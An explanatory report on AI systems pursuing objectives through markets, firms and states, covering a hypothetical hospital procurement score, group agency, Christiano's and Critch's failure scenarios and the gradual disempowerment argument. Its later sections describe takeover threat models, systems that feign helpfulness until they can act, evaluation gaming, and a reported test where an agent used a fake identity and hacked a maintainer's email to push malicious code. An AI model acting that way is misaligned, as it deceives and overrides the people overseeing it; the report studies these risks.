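# Can AI systems pursue goals through human institutions?

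## What it would mean for an institution to carry out an AI system's goal

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that coordinates people. Markets, firms, government offices and hospitals are all institutions in this sense. The people in them act on orders, prices and forms whose origin they often do not know. This makes large-scale cooperation possible, and it also means an institution can carry out an objective that no one in it has adopted.

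Institution-mediated agency is the pursuit of an objective by getting organisations, markets or officials to carry out the steps. Much writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) instead pictures a machine that acts directly, by breaking into computers or by force. Versions of the institutional idea appear in early accounts of influence-seeking models and of a "production web" of automated firms, and in the later argument that people face gradual disempowerment without a takeover. The economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) gives a milder version in economic terms in *AI and the Economy*. He describes institutions as the rules, procedures and decision-making structures that organise economic life, and writes that software that sets insurance prices or screens job applicants has become part of that structure, whereas earlier software was only a tool inside it.

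In this report, a system's objective is the outcome or score that its choices tend to bring about, regardless of who set it or whether anything inside the system represents it. By this definition, even a thermostat has an objective. An investigator can therefore ask where a piece of software is steering people before deciding whether the software has anything like a mind.

The other term, "agent", has two meanings. In economics and law, an agent acts for someone else, called the principal. A purchasing officer, for example, is the agent of the hospital board. In philosophy, an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, on its own behalf or another's. A program that does work for a hospital is plainly its agent in the economists' sense, but people disagree about whether it is one in the philosophers' sense.

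### A hospital's purchasing assistant

An institution could carry out an AI system's goal even if the system itself did very little. In a hypothetical example, a public hospital buys gloves, syringes and infusion pumps with the help of an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads suppliers' bids and scores each out of 100, with 70 points for price and 30 for a record of delivering on time. Scoring delivery takes some judgement because the records are messy. The assistant then prints a ranked list, and a purchasing officer reads it and signs. Its task ends there, and it cannot place an order, write to a supplier or move money.

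A hospital's purchasing officer may choose any supplier from an AI assistant's ranked list, but must justify in writing any choice other than the top-ranked one, and an auditor may read that justification a year later. So on most days the officer approves the top-ranked supplier. Forty other hospitals in the region install the same assistant, and their officers do the same.

Sales managers soon notice that second place brings in almost no business. For years, one glove maker has kept six months of spare stock in a warehouse in case of an epidemic. This adds about 4 per cent to its price, and the score doesn't count spare stock. The firm gives up the warehouse and cuts its price. Within a year its rivals do the same, except for one, which loses the hospitals' orders and closes its glove line. When an epidemic comes, the region runs out of gloves in three weeks.

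In this example, people took every step that changed anything, while the assistant only sorted lists. The officers were avoiding paperwork, and the sales managers were responding to lost bids. Yet the market has come to match the score, mostly because of two conditions outside the software. Officers were subject to the rule about written justifications, and forty hospitals bought in the same way. Without these conditions, the same list would have been only advice.

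### Four places an objective can come from

The story so far leaves open where the objective came from, and the remedy depends on the answer.

An operator may have assigned it. The board wanted to spend less per item and told the vendor so, and the vendor chose the weights of 70 and 30. The board is then the principal, the shortage is the result of an instruction that left something out, and a better instruction should help. Give ten points for spare stock and some of the warehouses will reopen. (No calculation can tell the board that ten is the right number. Somebody has to decide how much a full warehouse is worth against a cheaper glove, and once the number is in the software the decision looks technical.)

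The objective may instead be the model's own, meaning that training produced it and nobody intended it. Suppose the vendor trained the assistant on old lists and counted a list as good when the officer signed it quickly. Officers sign quickly when they recognise the name at the top, so the assistant learns to read the delivery records of well-known suppliers generously, although its instructions don't tell it to. Rewriting the instructions might do little to change this. A good test would be to swap in a model with a different training history, keep the instructions the same, and see whether the well-known suppliers drop down the list.

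In another version, the objective comes from the interaction of several systems. The suppliers also use software, which rejects any order likely to arrive late because suppliers lose points for late deliveries. As a result, hospitals at the end of mountain roads now get no bids. The ranking program has no rule about geography, the suppliers' programs have no rule about leaving hospitals without gloves, and an engineer who tested either program alone would find it working as intended.

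The goal may also have been the institution's own already, with the AI system only pursuing it more thoroughly. The hospital budgets one year at a time, so it counts savings now but not the risk of an epidemic in some later year. Its clerks were choosing the cheapest bidder long before the hospital installed an assistant, but they had time to compare bids for only a few dozen items a month, and they made exceptions for a supplier who had helped out in a bad winter. The assistant compares bids for every item every day and makes no exceptions. Without it, the hospital would drift toward the same outcome more slowly.

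Real cases will often mix these origins. For example, an annual budget can lead to a crude instruction, and training can fill the gaps in that instruction with something nobody chose. Writers on AI risk worry most about an unintended goal of the model's own, which is also the hardest origin to establish because an investigator first has to rule out the other three.

### Whether a hospital can have goals at all

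Saying that a hospital has its own objective, in more than the sense in which a thermostat has one, assumes that a hospital can have goals. The philosopher List (2021) defends that assumption in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

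List's argument that some groups meet this definition builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit and has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of certain organised groups without describing them as goal-directed. Economists, for example, model firms as maximising profit, and Cold War scholars modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The second is that if we must ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is also why we believe in gravity. The argument covers firms, courts and states, but not pedestrians who happen to be on a street or, List adds, workers on strike, who act together but remain individual agents. A market is probably not an agent by this standard either, because its buyers and sellers have no common procedure for reaching a judgement,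 but it can still carry an objective, as the glove market did.

A sceptic will answer that "the hospital decided" is shorthand for what its members decided. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit discusses a legal case in which it is hard to restate the group's decision as decisions of its members. Three judges must decide whether to order a retrial, which the law requires if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or someone forced the appellant to confess.

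| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Two of the three judges favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each of the two grounds for it. The appellant gets a retrial if the court votes on the outcome, but not if it votes on each ground and draws its conclusion from those votes. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, so the ruling depends on the procedure as well as on the judges.

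List and Pettit generalized this in a proof about voting on logically connected questions. If a voting rule accepts any consistent opinions, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way by the votes on that question alone, it cannot guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent. In practice, a program that changes a hospital purchasing committee's voting form from one vote on the supplier to separate votes on price, safety and delivery can change what the hospital buys, even if no member changes their opinion.

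The realist view of groups has long had opponents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that respect for the dignity of the individual requires us to admit that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions. A more recent objection is that the puzzle of the judges assumes they vote sincerely, when they could vote tactically. Suppose Judge A wants a retrial and sits in the court that votes on grounds. A can get the retrial by forming a majority with B that the confession was forced, even though A doesn't believe it was. The court's decision then follows from what A wanted, and attributing a mind to the court adds nothing to the explanation.

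This is a serious objection for small bodies whose members care about the result and can guess one another's votes. It is weaker for an organisation whose officers sign hundreds of orders for items they have no stake in. Even someone who fully accepts the objection and holds that only individuals act still has to explain why so many individuals in the glove market acted in the direction of the score.

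### Corporations as artificial agents

If agency does not require being a single human, then it does not depend on what the agent is made of either. List concludes that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one whose hardware is social instead of electronic. Others had made the comparison before him. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) pointed out that a corporation can own property, sign contracts, set goals and plan how to reach them, and so fits a standard textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a 2017 talk. According to Boing Boing (2017), he sees them as machines that people designed to pursue growth above any moral consideration, and suspects that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are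 projecting a fear of their own companies onto computers.

How such an agent's abilities compare with a person's is a separate question. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says corporations can be called superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense. It notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any existing human group.

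The comparison between corporations and AI systems fails because they depend on people in different ways. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, observes that corporations are aggregations of people whose decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. List similarly concedes that people make up a group agent but typically only design an AI system and set it running. A firm cannot act unless some of its members do, so software that works through a firm also depends on people acting. The assistant's ranking has no effect until an officer signs and a supplier ships, and either could refuse.

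How much protection that gives depends on those people's position. List holds that individuals are responsible for what a group does only to the extent that they helped enact, authorise or design it, and he counts a manager or official as enacting it only if that person is "knowing, willing, and uncoerced". In the hospital, the officer enacts, the board authorises and the vendor designs, but an officer who has never seen how the score works hardly counts as knowing.

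When each individual bears only a small share of the responsibility for a harm, the shares may add up to much less than the harm warrants. Pettit's example, which List repeats, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry whose sinking in the English Channel in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppy safety practice throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List thinks the law should have treated the company itself as responsible. He proposes that society permit powerful AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to answer for the results.

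### Large models as social technologies

A group of social and cognitive scientists rejects describing present AI as an agent. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) place large models in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Two of the group, Farrell and Shalizi, had made the point earlier in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, where they argued that markets and bureaucracies are much older examples of the same kind of thing as language models. The shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, had become a popular image for these models.

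All members of this family compress information. A buyer of gloves doesn't need to know about rubber harvests or dock strikes, because the price condenses them into one number. Government statistics and bureaucratic categories also condense information. These summaries leave out detail that nobody can recover from them, and missing that detail can cause harm. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks relied on a few key variables to set their course and paid little attention to the housing market, where instabilities built up until the 2008 crisis.

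The article argues that a large model condenses an enormous body of human writing and lets its users rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals. On this view, it is a category mistake to see a large model as a developing agent, and making the model bigger will not turn it into one, though the article allows that some other kind of AI might one day be an agent.

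List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that a language model can be correctly described as computing likely continuations of text, and that this does not rule out also explaining its behavior by what it believes and wants. People are made of cells, and we still explain why they vote or keep promises by citing their beliefs and desires. He also answers the charge that a model is a "stochastic parrot", which only produces statistically fitting strings of words. Accurate internal representations of the world help predict text, so training may produce them as a by-product, and he cites experiments that found units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates.

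The disagreement is about whether describing a system as goal-directed explains something that describing it as a summary of human writing misses. Calling the system goal-directed explains very little about the cover letter, but a good deal more about a model that an owner has left in charge of a shop for weeks. The shop case seems hard to reconcile with Farrell and colleagues' confidence that bigger models of the same design cannot become agents. List's argument makes it reasonable to look for goals in a model, but it gives no example of a model that picked up a goal nobody gave it.

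Even if the social-technology view is entirely right, only one of the four origins would shrink: the model's own goal would be reduced to a slant left by training. The rest of the question would remain, and it is older than computers. The historian William Cronon recounts how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators found that they could blend good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher-priced grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers knew that they were losing money but had trouble saying how, because the scheme looked like a technical matter. We don't need to ascribe a goal to a grading scheme to ask who gained from it and why the farmers kept selling. We can ask similar questions about the assistant's score,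 because it is the same kind of grade.

### Four questions for each case

Both camps can therefore accept the same questions about a trading crash, a welfare office or a warehouse.

1. **Where did the objective come from?** The candidates are an operator, the model's training, the interaction of several systems, and the institution itself. Written instructions and training records count as evidence here, and so does what happened when someone changed one part and left the others alone.

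2. **By what order, price or rule did it reach people?** For the hospital's officers it was the rule about written justifications. For the glove makers it was the loss of orders, which reached people who had never heard of the assistant.

3. **Did those people know, and could they refuse?** The officers could refuse at the cost of some paperwork. The supplier that refused lost its glove business. A right to say no is worth little to someone who cannot see what they are agreeing to, or who cannot afford to use it.

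4. **What stopped it?** Farrell and colleagues point out that libel law, deposit insurance and securities regulators tempered earlier social technologies, and that none of these arose on its own: people inside and outside the industries worked for them over a long time. The hospitals had nothing of the kind, and the ranking went on until the gloves ran out.

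## Early accounts of automated firms and institutions slipping from human control

In the glove market, a crude score caused harm through people acting for ordinary reasons. Before chatbots came into wide use, two researchers described something similar happening across a whole economy. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, published his account in 2019. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher concerned with the risk of human extinction, published his in 2021. Both describe people losing control of the institutions that run their world, but they disagree about the cause. The most useful work would be making each AI system do what its owner wants if Christiano is right, and getting the owners to agree with one another if Critch is.

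### Getting what can be measured

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubts the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error alone can't show which advice helps Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime.

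Institutions already favor what they can measure, and machine learning strengthens that tendency because it can search an enormous number of strategies for one that raises a given measure. Christiano expects people to choose proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, that diverge from their real goals over time. For example, a police force that aims for few complaints and a public that feels safe may start by preventing crime, but it ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Firms' profits at first reflect the value they deliver to consumers, but eventually come mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who try to do some good with their gains end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded.

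For a while people notice and fix the proxies, much as the hospital board could add ten points for spare stock. But as the arrangement grows more complex, fixing it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to machines that also learn by trial and error against some measure. Millions of systems pursuing the old targets then resist large reforms. People may never all agree at any one time that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer for some time. A state that sharply slows the process falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

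This story does not require an AI system with its own goal. Operators choose the proxies, and the institutions were already drifting toward them.

### Systems that behave well until they no longer need to

Christiano's other story does depend on a goal that nobody assigned. Training searches through a huge number of ways of choosing actions and keeps those that score well. If one of these aims at gaining influence and understands its situation, it will score well in order to be deployed and trusted. Its score therefore can't distinguish it from a system that aims only to do the job.

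Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. It might do so often, because a wide variety of goals give a system reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, and may arrive at something that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

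AI systems that seek influence would be difficult to remove. If overseers give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful, the best way for a system to gain influence is to seem helpful. Overseers can detect the pretence only while they understand more than the system does. Once people no longer do, another machine has to oversee the system, and that machine could have the same flaw.

Early on, an AI system pursuing its own goals makes itself useful inside institutions. It earns money for its owners and gives sensible policy advice so that more officials will consult it. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act. The systems' behaviour changes once people could no longer recover from many of them failing together, a point probably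 reached during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. People could also lose control without violence. Military leaders might issue an order, find that nobody carries it out, and then discover that their emergency response depends on the same automated systems.

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, objected that this kind of writing leads readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies. He argued that any serious army would be automated by then, so people in a conflict with AI systems would face military force they could not overcome. The economist Robin Hanson also criticised the scenario. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that economic research on principals and agents deals with very different situations, so its findings don't transfer easily to AI. Their reply weakens Hanson's criticism, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

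### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which no single system sets out to take over.

1. Technology companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling conflicts among staff.

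2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and in places replaces the chief executive.

3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run with no input from companies outside it.

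4. One of these firms builds an engineering assistant, which also improves the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most firms in the web, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

5. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that a court looking for harm to consumers can hardly find any. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.

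6. People eventually agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and supply basic needs. Production slowly uses up or ruins farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

Critch then retells the story with different details to show that it always ends the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom until stricter countries loosen theirs. A faster version takes little more than a year and involves programs that hold and spend digital currency under rules written into their code. These programs arrange free houses and cars for homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation.

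Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever particular agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because if one firm declines to automate, its customers go to a firm that did. Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent. He also thinks some of these processes are good, such as the routines that keep high-reliability organisations safe.

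The idea suggests that a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can stop an automated decision, may not prevent a disaster. In a companion story by Critch, two countries watch each other's weapons with AI and threaten total retaliation. Retaliation is automatic in one version, while in the other, officers have public orders to retaliate when the system detects an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. The officers have no independent way to check the alarm, and the policy of deterrence leaves them little to decide.

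Critch acknowledges forerunners, including the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of companies that run without people and Philip K. Dick's short story *Autofac*. He adds that correcting or shutting down one firm may fail because another takes its place, and that it could even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete. He considers both approaches valuable and probably necessary.

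### The dispute under Critch's post

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy was among the first to object in the comments. She thought the story described a familiar problem, because its management assistants were plainly not aligned with the firms' owners, meaning they weren't trying to do what the owners wanted. Critch asked her to point to a single decision that showed this.

Christiano made the same objection in detail. He asked why a firm aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production. Such a firm, he argued, would also automate fully, trade with the other firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but at some point it would give the proceeds to its owners or spend them as the owners wished. He asked where in the story the firm does something else. If the automated chief executive saw disaster coming, it could explain this to the board. And if the machines could still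 secure electricity for their factories, machines that cared about their owners would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for them.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and he described how company boards could approve each step away from human interests. At first, a board and its automated chief executive meet regularly to check that the firm is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to strike a bargain, and Critch suggests that antitrust law is one of the obstacles.

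Christiano saw this as a central example of misalignment, since the system keeps its owner content day by day while drifting further from what the owner really wants. It was about what he would expect if researchers made no progress on the problem at all. He also thought competition was too weak to support Critch's argument, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take a tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy.

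Critch accepted that preserving human values is only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a real advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them puts efficiency first, and its firms pull their country ahead. The other country copies them to keep up. Christiano asked why people who only want power should outcompete people who care about human welfare and also reinvest their money. He also asked for an example of how the production-minded parts of two countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money and shrink. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that the departments best at such deals would be those selected for speed and simplicity.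 This reply is weak because firms with humane owners could make the same deals, and Critch doesn't show why they would be worse at it.

Shulman doubted that governments would stand by, because the leading powers regulate companies over harms far smaller than extinction and have so far avoided a nuclear war. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell leaders they were about to die along with everyone else, and that a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Another commenter answered that leaders might trust a system with military decisions because it was excellent at other things, and learn too late that it made those decisions badly. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power or system.

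In a separate interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure to develop AI is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. Near the end of the thread, Critch wrote that failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem, and Christiano replied that they were broadly on the same page. They still disagreed about what a new researcher should work on and how reliable companies would require their systems to be before using them.

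### What it would take to drive an aligned firm out of business

A firm's automated manager might do what its owners want even when that slows the firm down. It might wait for the board's approval and refuse to buy up water that a town needs. Whether competition would drive this firm out of business depends on conditions that the two men mostly left implicit.

What happens to the aligned firm depends partly on how buyers choose. If second place is worth almost nothing, as in the glove market, and the firm's margin is too thin to absorb the cost, it closes. If customers also care about other things, or the firm has some profit to spare, it only grows more slowly.

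Christiano calculated how much an owner would lose by accumulating wealth more slowly than other investors. If the average investor saves 99 per cent of income and one owner saves 95 per cent, that owner's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller in a simple model where everyone earns the same return on wealth. If the economy grows by a factor G, the average savings rate is a, and the owner's savings rate is s, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of G^(s/a), so the owner keeps a fraction G^(s/a − 1) of the original share. With Christiano's numbers, this fraction is about 0.69, a loss of roughly a third. The same formula applies to a firm whose board meetings reduce its growth rate by 4 per cent.

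The result is much worse for people who save as they do now. Christiano puts the present global savings rate at about 25 per cent. An owner who saved at that rate while the average was 99 per cent would become ten times richer but end up with about a thousandth of the original share. That owner could buy far more manufactured goods if factories kept making them cheaper. But the supply of farmland is fixed, and if its price rose in step with the whole economy, the owner could afford only a thousandth as much land as before. People who live on wages and own nothing have no share to begin with.

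Laws can change these outcomes. Christiano points out that taxes usually move far more from high savers to low savers than his example involves. A rule that made every firm wait for its board would slow them all equally, so none would be at a disadvantage. Critch's story therefore works only if rivals can move somewhere with looser rules, as in his version with competing countries, and if tax and property systems break down.

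When an aligned firm closes, its owners can sell what is left and buy shares in the winning firm, which is presumably very profitable. The story can end in extinction only if the winning firm's owners do not mind what it is doing or cannot stop it.

Owners might not mind, or might not notice in time, because a rising share price is a poor guide to their interests. Eric Drexler, in *How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear*, a comment in the same thread, gives the example of someone whose shares gain value while the company poisons the society they live in, leaving them worse off. If an AI system faithfully maximised the share price, the fault would lie in the goal it was assigned.

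If the owners want to stop and can't, the natural explanation is Christiano's, that their systems no longer obey them. Critch's version with the automated banks suggests another possible explanation, because there the government could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Christiano came close to this view in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, where he said that once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other options left, and the collective system could stop them from reversing the change. Jan Kulveit and co-authors later built the gradual disempowerment argument around institutions that no longer need people.

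Competition can explain why a careful firm closes even if nothing is wrong with its AI. It is a much weaker explanation for why the owners of the surviving firms would lose control of them, and on that point Christiano is more convincing. But his confidence depends on owners having capital, governments working and AI advisers being honest.

### What has appeared since

Today's evidence best supports the part of these stories in which AI systems learn to satisfy the measure they are judged by. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Christiano and Hinton described models that learn to game their grading because training rewards a high score instead of real help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's example, which came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted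 malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second identity that posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

This is institution-mediated agency on a small scale, since the agent tried to get its way through a software project's own review process. It only partly matches the influence-seeking story. The testers had set the task, and the agent sought influence over the maintainer in order to finish it. The agent also did not spend years behaving well before it acted. Another remark by Christiano comes closer to describing that early good behavior. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust to what they think the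 evaluator wants.

Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe a larger case, in which groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They were marking the anniversary of a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they were hardly neutral, but the behaviour they describe is close to what Christiano feared in 2019. Before these incidents, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most models of the time pretty well aligned and worried mainly about later ones. It remains conjecture that any model seeks influence as a goal that persists across tasks and over years.

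Only the opening steps of the production web have real-world counterparts. Management software is common, and a few experimenters have let language models run small firms. No group of companies can yet supply itself with materials, energy and machines without human workers. Competition among AI developers is the most recognisable part of the scenario. Critch had listed a race to the bottom on safety standards as an example of the kind of process he described. Christiano used the same phrase in Toronto and blamed the attitude that if one company holds back, another will go ahead.

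Christiano's forecasts have become much more urgent. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview by Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These figures are one expert's judgements and are not based on a calculation.

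He now also describes a different route. In Häggström's summary in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company, copies itself out, takes over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrows the government. This resembles the sudden takeover he had called unlikely, though he had added in *What failure looks like* that very fast progress would bring events closer to that stereotype, with the same basic problems playing out inside one AI lab instead of across the world. Outside institutions would still matter. In a lecture reported by Gibbs, he said that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other, until someone in the street could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI, the government or the technology companies.

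Christiano's immediate proposal, like Critch's work, concerns what companies do together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, a lab that slowed down for safety could see a rival steal its methods and get ahead. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, expects the security work to take months, perhaps as many as 12, and admits that few people share his view. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

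## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics

Christiano and Critch both described people losing control of automated firms, but neither fully explained why owners, voters and officials, who start out with all the formal power, would be unable to take control back. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud offer an explanation. They argue that formal power has always been supported by institutions' need for people. If machines can do the work more cheaply, votes and shares will no longer have that support. By October 2026 the paper had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

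### Six claims

The paper's argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them explicitly, by voting, buying or striking. The systems also serve people implicitly, because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
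4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a fault in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to feed themselves. The authors regard that as an existential catastrophe.

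The glove market was a small example of the fourth claim. The second and third are what the paper adds to the earlier accounts.

Implicit alignment works even when nobody in charge cares about the people affected. For example, a mining company pays for a clinic because sick miners can't dig, and a king who would prefer to rule alone summons a parliament because he needs money for a war. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this pressure because every society so far has had it.

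Explicit alignment also depends on implicit alignment. A strike works only if the employer loses something when workers stay home, and a boycott works only if customers have wages to withhold. Even a government that loses an election leaves office partly because clerks, soldiers and taxpayers might stop cooperating if it stayed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the disempowerment worry by pointing out that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". People would certainly keep those powers in law, but the third claim is about whether those in office would still have to obey the law.

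### Wages, spending and the pressure to adopt

Workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. These figures overlap because one measures income and the other measures spending. Workers have some say in how firms operate because they can object, quit or report a crime. Their spending also leads firms to produce food, housing and music. If AI took over most work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and household spending probably would too. More production would then serve other buyers, such as AI companies that want chips and electricity.

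The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, although they may be living better than before. This happens to the low saver who grows ten times richer but keeps only a thousandth of their original share of wealth. If it happened to households as a whole, most factories and power stations would serve somebody else. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer be sure of getting what they need, perhaps because data centres outbid them for land and energy. Rising living standards would therefore be evidence against absolute disempowerment, but little evidence for or against relative disempowerment.

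Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms and governments would adopt AI even if many people disliked the results. The first is competition, since a company that keeps slower human staff loses customers. Second, AI is much easier to scale than human labor. A company can copy a trained model in hours, while a surgeon takes more than a decade to train. Third, regulation lags behind the technology, and many countries tax wages more heavily than machines. The fourth reason is anticipatory disinvestment. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, so people become less competitive before AI has overtaken them.

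The economist and Nobel laureate Roger Myerson notes in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an employee with new skills can demand a higher wage. This gives a firm one more reason to train a machine rather than a person.

### A state that lives on AI profits

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and some uprisings have succeeded because soldiers refused. Officials have some discretion in applying the rules, so they can make exceptions or delay, and they can also leak to the press. If AI systems generated the revenue, guarded the streets and processed the files, a state could do without all three groups.

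The nearest existing comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. A government funded by oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but few political rights, which looks like relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical support, and named rentier states as one case where the argument has some empirical support.

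But the comparison with oil states is inconclusive. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that predate oil wealth can survive it. In one way the comparison also understates the risk, because oil states still need human police, soldiers and clerks, and a heavily automated state might not need them.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate how a government's incentives could change. A country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then triples national income while wages fall to a quarter of what they were. Amounts are in billions of an imaginary currency.

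| Illustration with invented figures | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Revenue from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Revenue from profits | 80 | 570 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 615 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |
| Net effect on the budget of a health programme that costs 20 and raises wages by 15% | +7 | −13 |
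| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | 7% | 0.7% |
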